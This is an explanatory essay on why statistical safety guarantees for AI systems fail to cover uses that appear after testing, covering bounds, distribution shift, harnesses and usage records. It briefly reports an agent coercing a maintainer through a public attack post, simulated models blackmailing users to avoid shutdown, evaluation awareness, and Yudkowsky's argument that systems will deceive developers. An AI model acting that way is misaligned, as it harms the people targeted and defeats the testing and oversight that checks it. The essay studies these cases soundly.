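# Stating safety guarantees over uses of AI systems that do not yet exist

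## What a safety guarantee says about uses

A statistical safety guarantee is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a system fails on no more than a given share of its uses. Engineers have long worked with such figures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known one, which requires civil transport aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation but does not count software faults. Artificial intelligence has no comparable figure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Part of the difficulty is that a guarantee covers only the uses its author considered, and people keep finding new uses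 for the same system.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. The assistant rests on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A guarantee for it needs six parts. The system is whatever the retailer tests: the model version, its instructions and the software around it. A use is one occasion on which someone puts the system to work, here one customer's question. Failure needs a definition sharp enough for two people to agree on a case, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address. The reference distribution, written P, is the population of uses over which the claim holds, with their frequencies. It might be all the questions that customers sent between January and March, in the proportions in which they sent them. The remaining parts are two numbers: the bound e,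 which is the highest failure rate the claim allows, and the confidence 1 − d, where d is the largest chance that the testing method produces a bound lower than the true rate. Together they give the standard form:

> With confidence 1 − d, a use drawn from P fails with probability at most e.

How often each kind of use occurs in P matters as much as which kinds P includes. If a kind of question makes up one use in ten thousand, the system can fail on it every time and still add only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate.

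A safety guarantee also needs to define what counts as one use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with the published summary of tests on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found four prompts for which they judged at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Because the summary counts prompts, readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09%, at 95% confidence), but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate for the individual responses that users receive.

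Safety engineers use something similar to P but looser, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. One of a safety case's four components is its scope, the conditions under which the argument is valid. The paper's sample objective also includes a number, a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

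### An example with 3,000 uses

The retailer draws 3,000 questions at random from P, runs the assistant on each and finds no leaked address. This does not put the failure rate at zero. If the true rate is p and the uses are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − e)^3000 = 0.05

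e = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

So the bound is just under 0.1%, or one use in a thousand. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n trials with no failures, the 95% bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With one failure among the 3,000, the bound would rise to about 0.16%.

Kaur also uses this calculation to find how many trials a tester needs. If a system's true failure rate is 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 trials to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A rate of 0.01% requires 29,956 trials, and 0.001% requires nearly 300,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 items.

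A bound of 0.1% still allows a thousand failures in a million uses. The 95% means that a system whose true failure rate is above the bound would pass such a test without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant's rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on one's beliefs before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate a probability of that second kind for running time. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it fails within the next 1,000.

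The calculation assumes, among other things, that the test results are independent. If testers write 300 questions and then paraphrase each of them ten ways, the 3,000 items provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would. A standard correction, which Kaur applies to safety tests, divides the count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar items and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 items count as about 1,580, and the bound nearly doubles, to 0.19%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly, but clustering weakens a clean result under either method. When an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the previous answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

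The calculation also assumes that the check for failure is reliable. If the retailer's checker misses half of all leaked addresses, the 0.1% bound applies only to the leaks it can catch, and the bound on all leaks is 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for reviewers of drug trials, addresses the same problem. For any trial with no adverse events, it advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

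The retailer tests in April to learn about May, which requires that the later uses come from the same P and that the assistant behave in May as it did in the test. The first condition fails under distribution shift, a difference between the uses a system was tested on and the uses it later receives. The second can fail if the model is updated, or if it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and acts differently. Kaur gives the extreme case of distribution shift, in which all the harm lies in a set of uses that almost never appears in the test but makes up almost all later use. The test can then come out clean even though nearly every later use fails. Without some assumption that links the two populations, a clean test therefore puts no upper limit on later failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this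 link the transport assumption and points out that the test does not check it.

### Four claims that people confuse

People could sum up the retailer's test in four ways, and each commits them to something different.

| Claim | Wording for the retailer's assistant | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Bound over a distribution | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of questions drawn from P lead to a leak | A true leak rate on P above 0.1%; a single leak is not enough |
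| Worst-case claim | No question of any kind leads to a leak | One leak |
| Forecast of a rate | About 0.02% of next quarter's questions will lead to a leak | Next quarter's count |
| Test score | The assistant passed 3,000 questions out of 3,000 | A mistake in the record |

Careful authors state which population a bound covers. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that turns plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering language. All 604 test cases ended without errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the tested mixture, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about arbitrary inputs. A smaller sample gives a much weaker bound. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), on methods for evaluating AI, reports no false admissions among 20 components, so the true rate could still be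 as high as 13.9%. That result met the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, but it guarantees nothing about classes of component that the test did not include. A bound can also show that a system performs poorly. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) certifies low upper limits on how often a system chooses a suitable tool, over a declared distribution of tools.

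Testing cannot establish a worst-case claim when the possible inputs are unlimited. Establishing one requires a proof, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI systems that plan and act, and found none that offers formally grounded guarantees for a whole task.

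Unlike a forecast, which should be close to the true value but can err in either direction, a bound fails only when the true value falls on the wrong side of it, and this should be rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe statistical models that use the times of a program's past failures to estimate how long it will run before the next one. For one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, as engineers removed faults. They regard such models as sophisticated extrapolation, which can be trusted only while the process that produces failures remains similar to the one already observed.

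A test score measures performance only on the test items. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy falls short of a guarantee about uses, because the questions people ask may not resemble those in the benchmark.

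### Why P is hard to state for a general-purpose model

The company that developed the underlying model is in a worse position than the retailer, which can at least read its own customers' questions. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks, and use "open-ended domains" to mean environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. Users choose the tasks, other companies build products on the model and choose which tools to connect, and the organisations that run those products choose the settings and permissions. To write down P, the developer would have to predict how often each combination of these choices will occur.

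Operating systems posed a milder form of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. They concluded that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment. For a widely available AI model, the scope in a safety case tends to be vague about that environment. In the sample case by Buhl and colleagues, for example, anyone with a free online account can reach the model. This specifies who may use it but not the frequencies in P.

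Existing test sets do not supply the description of uses that a safety guarantee needs. Kaur compared two widely cited sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that the queries came from ordinary use, and that test sets written to imitate attackers might be much closer to real attacks.

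A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it do more, programmers surround it with a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding. A model in a harness can work as an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans to achieve goals, adapts along the way and works with little or no human oversight. An affordance is something a system is able to do in its setting, such as send email, run code or move money. Affordances depend on the harness and the permissions as well as the model. For example, an assistant told to "refund this order" can make the payment if it has access to the retailer's bank account, but in a chat window without tools it can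 only reply with text.

For this reason, a guarantee has to count the harness as part of the system. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers, because inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing may all differ once the harness is in place. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a more precise example, about memory. In it, testers start an agent ten times at each step of a dangerous four-step task, and it never gets past any step. (The agent's success in such a test counts as a failure for the guarantee.) If every slip sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over as many as 169 single-step attempts. If the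 agent keeps its progress after each step, the same results justify that limit for only 10 attempts.

Suppose that, some months after its test, the retailer connects the assistant to the payment system, and the assistant begins to send refunds when customers ask for them. The bound of 0.1% still holds for questions drawn from P, the questions of January to March. But P contains no refunds carried out by the assistant, because it could not yet issue them, and the definition of failure does not include sending money to the wrong account. The guarantee therefore does not cover refunds. The developer of the underlying model faces the same problem across every product built on it, because important uses may appear that nobody had when the model was tested.

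## What it means for a use not to exist yet

Refunds were new to the retailer's assistant because it had gained a tool. Uses can also be new in other ways, and the kind of newness determines what can be guaranteed about them. A probability distribution such as P is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A later use may have had a low probability under P, had a probability of zero, or been missing from the list. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, separates the last two cases. Someone may consider an event and judge it impossible, or may never have suspected that it could exist. An unsuspected event can look quite plausible once it has happened.

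### Five kinds of novelty

| Kind of novelty | Example | Standing under P |
|---|---|---|
| A known use becomes more common | Questions about customs duty rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 | Low probability |
| New content arrives through a known interface | Customers ask about a product that went on sale in May | Zero probability for those exact questions |
| A new affordance appears | The assistant can issue refunds | No place on the list |
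| Known parts combine | An assistant that reads email can now also change delivery addresses | Zero probability, or no place if testers listed each tool separately |
| Evaluators lack the concepts to describe the use | Only past cases can serve as examples | No place on the list |

A change in frequency alone can break a bound. Suppose the assistant leaks an address every time a customer asks about customs duty. If one question in 10,000 is about customs duty, there is a 74% chance that the retailer's 3,000 test questions include none of them. If a new tariff then raises their share to one in 20, the overall failure rate rises from 0.01% to 5%, which is fifty times the bound of 0.1%.

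Whether content counts as new depends on how finely the testers describe a use. Nobody asked about the May product between January and March, so those exact questions had a frequency of zero. But customers could already type them into the chat window, and they are not new under the broader heading "questions about a product". The broader heading helps only if the assistant handles the new product about as well as the old ones.

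A new affordance changes the list itself, as the refunds did, because a use includes the tools and permissions of its setting.

Combinations are difficult mainly because there are so many of them. An operator who can use any combination of 20 connectors (links between an assistant and other services) has more than a million sets to choose from. Testing each connector alone does not show what happens when a message that arrives through one triggers an action through another. The same problem arises when many agents work together. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody can predict the joint behaviour of such systems from the properties of each agent. It calls this a distinguishing feature of these systems, but takes it as a premise and does not measure it.

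The evaluators could not have added uses of the last kind to the list, even if asked. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of early industrialists, who could not take a global greenhouse effect into account because it lay beyond the science they knew. They also count ordinary oversights as limited awareness, and they think the line between lacking a concept and failing to think of something is far from sharp. The difference still matters for a guarantee, because a longer meeting or a wider group of testers can fix an oversight but can't be expected to supply a concept that nobody has yet.

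### How often unseen types turn up

Statisticians can estimate how often something new will occur without knowing what it will be. Suppose the retailer's staff sort 10,000 sessions by type of task and find 120 types that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate divides the second number by the first:

share of further sessions that are of unseen types ≈ 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Suppose we remove one session at random from the record and look for its type among the other 9,999. For 120 of the 10,000 sessions, we would find no match. The removed session stands in for the next one to arrive, so about 1.2% of new sessions should also be of a type that the record lacks. Bernard Harris gives the complementary figure, here 98.8%, as an estimate of sample coverage, the share of the population that belongs to types already seen. Zabell traces the idea to Alan Turing's code-breaking work during the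 Second World War. Turing's statistical assistant, I. J. Good, developed it in print. Estimating the number of unseen types is a separate problem, and Bunge and Fitzpatrick's *Estimating the Number of Species* reviews many methods for it.

The estimate depends on how the staff sort requests into types. If they treat every differently worded request as its own type, nearly all types occur once and the estimate approaches 100%. If they put every request into a single type called "customer question", the estimate is zero.

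As long as sessions keep coming from the same source, a test can put an upper bound on the failure rate for unseen types. Of 3,000 fresh sessions drawn at random, about 36 would be of types missing from the record. If all 36 pass, the retailer can be 95% confident that the assistant fails on at most about 8% of such sessions. This bound is weak but valid, and it covers tasks that nobody had thought of.

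This reasoning fails when the source changes. Suppose that after the 10,000th session the retailer connects the payment system, and from then on one session in 20 is a refund. The share of sessions of unseen types is now 5% plus 1.2% of the remainder, or about 6.1%, five times the estimate. Nobody could have predicted this from the record, because the same 10,000 sessions, with 120 types seen once, would give 1.2% whether or not the retailer was about to add payments. The estimate also changes little afterwards, because the first refund adds one to the count of types seen once and the second removes it.

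### Probabilities for uses nobody has thought of

In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that reserves one extra category for types not yet observed. Zabell explains it with an urn that at first contains a single black ball. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back along with a ball of a new colour, and whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back along with another of the same colour. After N draws, the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/(N + 1). De Morgan's own version also allows for types known at the start.

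For 10,000 sessions this is about 0.01%, far below the Good-Turing figure. Zabell's more general version gives the black ball an adjustable weight θ, so the chance becomes θ/(N + θ). A weight of about 121 reproduces the 1.2%. But with any fixed weight, the chance of novelty shrinks towards zero as the record grows. That suits a naturalist on an island with a fixed set of species better than a product that gains new tools every few months.

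Zabell assigns probabilities to the pattern of repeats in a record, for example that the second session is like the first and the third is unlike either. He does not claim that anyone can assign a probability to "refund" before thinking of refunds. The mathematics requires that shuffling the sessions not change the probability of the pattern, which is the formal counterpart of "the same source". A launch date violates this requirement, because refunds can occur only after the launch. Zabell's theory therefore gives a probability that the next use will be of a new type only if that type could just as well have appeared earlier.

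The economics paper *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models how discoveries add to the possible states of the world. It defines a state as an assignment of one consequence to every available act. Two acts and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. One of the paper's examples is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck or for reaching India but not for an unknown continent. New acts also add states, even when their consequences are familiar. Option trading, for instance, gave investors new ways to make gains and losses that they already understood.

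Karni and Vierø treat newly discovered links between known things differently. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew of beds, water and fever, but gave zero probability to a link between them. In the terms used here, that link was a combination of known parts.

Ordinary Bayesian updating eliminates possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, works in the opposite direction. When a new possibility appears, the rule scales down the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If A had a probability of 0.75 and B of 0.25, and a newly discovered C receives 0.2, then A falls to 0.6 and B to 0.2. The rule does not determine the 0.2, and it applies only after someone has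 thought of C, so it cannot assign a probability to a use that nobody has conceived. Karni and Vierø (2014) later added beliefs about the likelihood of discovering unknown consequences, and a utility for consequences that nobody can yet describe.

Steele and Stefánsson deny that the old ratios always stay the same when a new possibility is added. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner had claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair, until another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. The party is a new possibility, but learning of it also makes an affair seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, both of which you had already considered. Similarly, a retailer who learns that the assistant can obey instructions in an incoming email should now consider leaked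 addresses more likely relative to other failures the retailer had already listed.

They propose adding a catch-all category for whatever the list has left out. They prefer a modest version that covers possibilities a person suspects are missing, because they doubt that anyone can make sense of one that covers every other way the world might be. A person planning a day at the beach might give sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4 and "some other weather" 0.2. Such a category can affect a decision. A policymaker might favour reflecting sunlight to cool the planet under every listed outcome, yet reject the plan because of what the list may omit.

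The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman takes a more radical position, using a screwdriver as his example. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Kauffman argues that its uses have no natural order and no definite number, and that no procedure could list them all in advance. Without a list, we cannot assign a probability to each use. This is a good objection to trying to complete P by thinking harder, but it does not rule out assigning a single probability to everything unlisted. The objection also concerns uses rather than affordances, which are often easier to list. An assistant with no route to a payment system cannot misdirect a payment, whatever people think of doing with it. This reply is much weaker once "run any code" is one of the affordances.

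A catch-all can thus carry a probability. A guarantee also requires an estimate of how often the system fails within the catch-all, which is much harder to establish. Steele and Stefánsson would object that people can judge unforeseen outcomes by past surprises. Their policymaker may expect harm because earlier technologies disrupted nature and society in ways nobody foresaw. That is a sensible basis for deciding whether to launch something, but to support a bound, the past surprises would have to be a fair sample of future ones, and one definition of failure would have to fit both. The retailer's past surprises all involved an assistant that could only write text, and its definition of failure did not mention misdirected money. If the catch-all covers 5% of future uses and nobody knows more than that, it may add anything from zero to five percentage points to the failure rate.

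### OpenClaw

These kinds of novelty mix in OpenClaw, a harness that equips agents with broad permissions and tools for personal use, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was meant to manage calendars, summarise emails and send reminders, and it became popular after a post on the site Hacker News in late January 2026.

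According to the announcement of its present name, OpenClaw began two months earlier as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". By the time of the announcement, it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like, and had drawn two million visitors in one week. It was renamed from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki, which gives the number of stars as 247,000. Stars and visits measure interest more than use, but *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested such agents against planted instructions, refers to millions of users within weeks.

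Users run OpenClaw on their own machines, connect it to a language model of their choice and can give it access to files, email accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and programming tools. None of this required the models' developers to release anything new. The retailer knows when it connects the payment system, but a model developer may learn of a new affordance only after outsiders have built it and many people have adopted it.

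In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the proposal as a minor potential speed improvement for an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed it. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* says he did so because the issue was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. Lynch and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

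How far the agent acted on its own is harder to establish. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Shambaugh wrote in a later post that the agent's operator neither ordered the attack nor reviewed it before publication, and then left the agent running for six more days. The operator is best placed to know this, but also has a reason to say it. The incident's title in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) includes the word "allegedly".

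A model developer writing a reference distribution in October 2025 could have included code contributions by AI systems, though at a lower frequency than the "tidal wave" that PC Gamer describes. Shambaugh's refusal was new content, but it reached the model as text through a known interface. The harness and the operator's permissions provided an affordance, the ability to publish a post without human review. A chat model could already have written the same attack, but a person would have had to post it.

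The use was new mostly because the agent combined familiar activities. It proposed code, read about a person, wrote an essay and published it in one unattended run, in which a rejected proposal could lead to a public attack on a stranger. The same software led to other combinations. While the project was changing its name, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which brought large numbers of them into contact. Press coverage of the matplotlib incident added another. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica attributed invented quotations to him and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. He guesses that a reporter's AI tool could not read his blog, which blocks such tools, and made up plausible quotations instead.

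Evaluators already had the concept needed to describe the incident. Lynch et al. (2025) had found models in simulated workplaces blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down, so an agent pressuring a person who stands in its way was already on at least one list of dangers. Evaluators could not know how often people would give agents the means to do this, or in which settings.

We also can't calculate a failure rate from the attack itself, because we would need to know how many sessions there were in which an agent met a refusal and could publish a reply. Those sessions take place on privately owned computers, and this agent used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

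## The argument that capability gains outrun any list of uses

OpenClaw gave existing models a new affordance, and people found uses for it within weeks. A more general argument holds that this will keep happening, and that no guarantee written in advance can keep up. It has four premises:

1. Gains in capability make new uses possible.
2. People adopt some of these uses so often, or with so much at stake, that they affect the system's overall safety.
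3. Nobody can specify all of these uses beforehand.
4. A guarantee covers only the uses it specifies.

The conclusion is that no guarantee issued in advance covers the uses a system will actually have.

Suppose the retailer replaces the model behind its assistant with one that can read photographs. Customers start to send pictures of damaged parcels, and some of the pictures show a neighbour's address label. The questions from January to March include no photographs, so the old test did not cover them. But the guarantee named the old model version as part of the system, so it never covered the new one, and the retailer can simply test again. The argument is a more serious threat if an unchanged model can acquire new uses.

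### Where the argument comes from

*Context disaster*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the explanatory website Arbital, gives the statistical core of the argument. Random draws from a barrel can support a guarantee about further draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. Yudkowsky adds that draws from one barrel can still be evidence about another that resembles it. He also argues that anyone who thinks the next barrel is different needs a specific reason, because a general doubt would apply just as well to whether electrons will have the same mass next year.

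His specific reason is that a more capable system has more options. Let U be the score that the system maximises and V the value of the outcome to people, with V = 0 if nobody runs the system at all. The system picks the option with the highest U. Trouble comes if

V(highest-U option in the narrow set) > 0 > V(highest-U option in the wide set)

Suppose the retailer's assistant aims to close as many complaints as possible. While it can only write text, its best option is to solve customers' problems. Once it can issue refunds, it can close nearly every complaint by refunding everyone. Its goal and how it chooses actions have not changed, and the earlier tests were accurate for the options it had then.

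*AGI Ruin*, an essay first posted in 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this reasoning to systems far more intelligent than people. It treats a rise in intelligence as a drastic distribution shift in itself. It argues that provoking later problems early, in a laboratory, would protect developers only if they forecast all the problems or some superset of them, managed to produce them, and found solutions that still worked later. Yudkowsky assumes that systems will begin to deceive their developers about midway through the sequence of problems, so he guesses that about half of the problems will first appear after that point. He thinks people would solve these problems if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither.

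Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers of sufficiently general systems cannot cover every deployment scenario in training. His argument does not assume superhuman intelligence. Even if developers covered every scenario possible at the time, new ones would arise later. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase in its way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training data are consistent with all three. Adding vases to the training data solves the problem only for vases. Plaut writes about training, but the same holds for testing, since a test on empty worktops provides no information about vases either. He also lists failures that his argument does not explain. Some were present in training but too rare for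 anyone to notice, and others arise when agents that each behave safely alone interact.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that questions about safety cannot be answered without specifying a context. Their argument does not depend on new capabilities. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, and a model that only writes the email has no access to that page. To refuse all phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails. The same capability can therefore have both safe and dangerous uses, and a guarantee about the model alone cannot distinguish them.

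Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mostly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they make an exception for content harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket statement. Some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and O'Keefe thinks developers have to decide case by case.

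### What usage records show

The premises about new uses and their adoption are empirical and can be tested against records of how people use models. The broadest study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), analysed over 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The tokens came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from many developers. Staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study. It calls the platform representative of overall use, but OpenRouter's records leave out companies' internal systems and models that people run on their own machines.

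Two studies by the developer Anthropic cover its own models in more detail. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and almost a million tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which connects other companies' software to its models. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by the kind of work. In the table, a turn is the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, stops with a question or is interrupted by the user. One turn in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile.

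| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, share of tokens | About 11%, early 2025 | Over 50%, late 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Reasoning models, share of tokens | Negligible, early 2025 | Over 50%, late 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Median Claude Code turn | About 45 seconds, autumn 2025 | About 45 seconds, early 2026 | Anthropic, February |
| 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 | Anthropic, February |
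| Fixing code, share of sessions | 33%, October 2025 | 19%, April 2026 | Anthropic, June |
| Operating software, share of sessions | 14%, October 2025 | 21%, April 2026 | Anthropic, June |
| Writing and data analysis, share of sessions | About 10%, October 2025 | About 20%, April 2026 | Anthropic, June |

The mix of uses changes fast. At least 17 in every 100 Claude Code sessions would have to change category to turn October's mix into April's. A forecast of failures based on October's traffic would have had to allow for that shift.

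The study counts tokens rather than uses, which makes the growth of programming on OpenRouter look more dramatic than it is, because programming requests are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming makes up half of all tokens, it makes up only about 20 to 25% of requests. The starting figure is also uncertain, since OpenRouter began to tag requests by category consistently only in May 2025. The tags come from a program that reads the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, these prompts come from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount, and such users may differ from the rest.

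Reasoning models work through a problem in several steps before they answer. Their growing share of traffic shows that people changed models, but those people may be asking the same questions as before. Tool calls are better evidence of new uses, because they involve affordances. Their share rose through 2025, apart from a spike in May that came largely from one customer's account. One customer could therefore visibly change the distribution of uses on a platform with millions of users.

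None of these figures shows a wholly new use. OpenRouter's program sorts requests into categories that Google had already defined, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well it can record novel behaviour. Anthropic's June study has nine fixed kinds of work. Its February study groups similar tool calls together, but its privacy rules remove any group with too few customers. A new use would therefore be invisible at first, when a developer would most like to know about it. The records do show that known uses can quickly become more or less common, which alone can break a bound, as in the example of customs questions.

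The best evidence in these records that capability gains create uses is indirect. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many still used it later. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. The study calls this the "Glass Slipper" effect. People with an unsolved task try each new model on it, and when one works, they build their systems around it and stay.

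This interpretation fits the premise well, because it describes tasks that were impossible before a particular release. However, the researchers could not read the prompts, so they could not see which tasks these users had or whether earlier models had failed at them. Habit or the difficulty of switching might produce the same curves. If the interpretation is right, it helps anyone who has to write down a reference distribution, because testers can study a use that arrives with a new model and then stays for months.

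The evidence on stakes is more reassuring, at least for early 2026. Software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic also found small groups of calls that retrieved patients' medical records, traded cryptocurrency or moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory, though it could not tell how many of these were simulations. Jobs with many calls also carry more weight in the sample, so the shares describe agents' actions rather than their tasks.

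### How a model gains uses without changing

Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, while the typical turn stayed the same length. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if capability alone determined how long people let the agent work, turn length should have jumped at each release. It suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product around the model also improved. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang.

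A smooth curve is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. If a release makes longer tasks possible and users take them up over several weeks as they discover what the model can do, the curve will rise gradually even though capability caused the whole increase. The curve also did not stay smooth. It fell from mid-January, while the number of users doubled, and the newsletter Latent Space reports that it recovered with the release of a new model, Opus 4.6. Changes in who was using the product may partly explain the movement in both directions.

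Claude Code usage provides other evidence of a lag, which does not depend on the shape of the curve. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Still, as people gradually come to trust a model, they could plausibly start using it for things it was capable of all along.

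Price and distribution can also change what models are used for. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, programming often made up over 80% of the traffic to xAI's models. In late November 2025, other uses, including roleplay, became noticeably more common. The change coincided with free access to an xAI model through some consumer applications, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute it to an influx of people who were not programmers. A guarantee based on traffic from early November would have described mostly programmers' requests, and that description could have gone out of date without any change in the model's capabilities.

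New techniques can make an existing model more capable. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), considers the possibility that outsiders find a better way to prompt a model or a better harness for it. If the technique worked through ordinary API access, many users could suddenly gain abilities that had never been tested for safety. Shah and colleagues call this potentially destabilizing.

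The first premise is therefore too narrow. Gains in capability make new uses possible, but so do a new harness, a lower price and users' growing trust. This makes the argument stronger in one respect, because new uses can appear even when a guarantee names the exact model version. For example, customers could start using the retailer's assistant in new ways even if the retailer never changed it.

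The lag also helps the people who write guarantees. If uses trail behind capabilities, a developer can test what a model can do before many people ask it to, and can watch a new use while it is still rare. The time this allows varies widely. Claude Code's longest turns took months to double in length, but OpenClaw became popular within weeks and ran on computers that no model developer could monitor.

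### Listing uses and describing them

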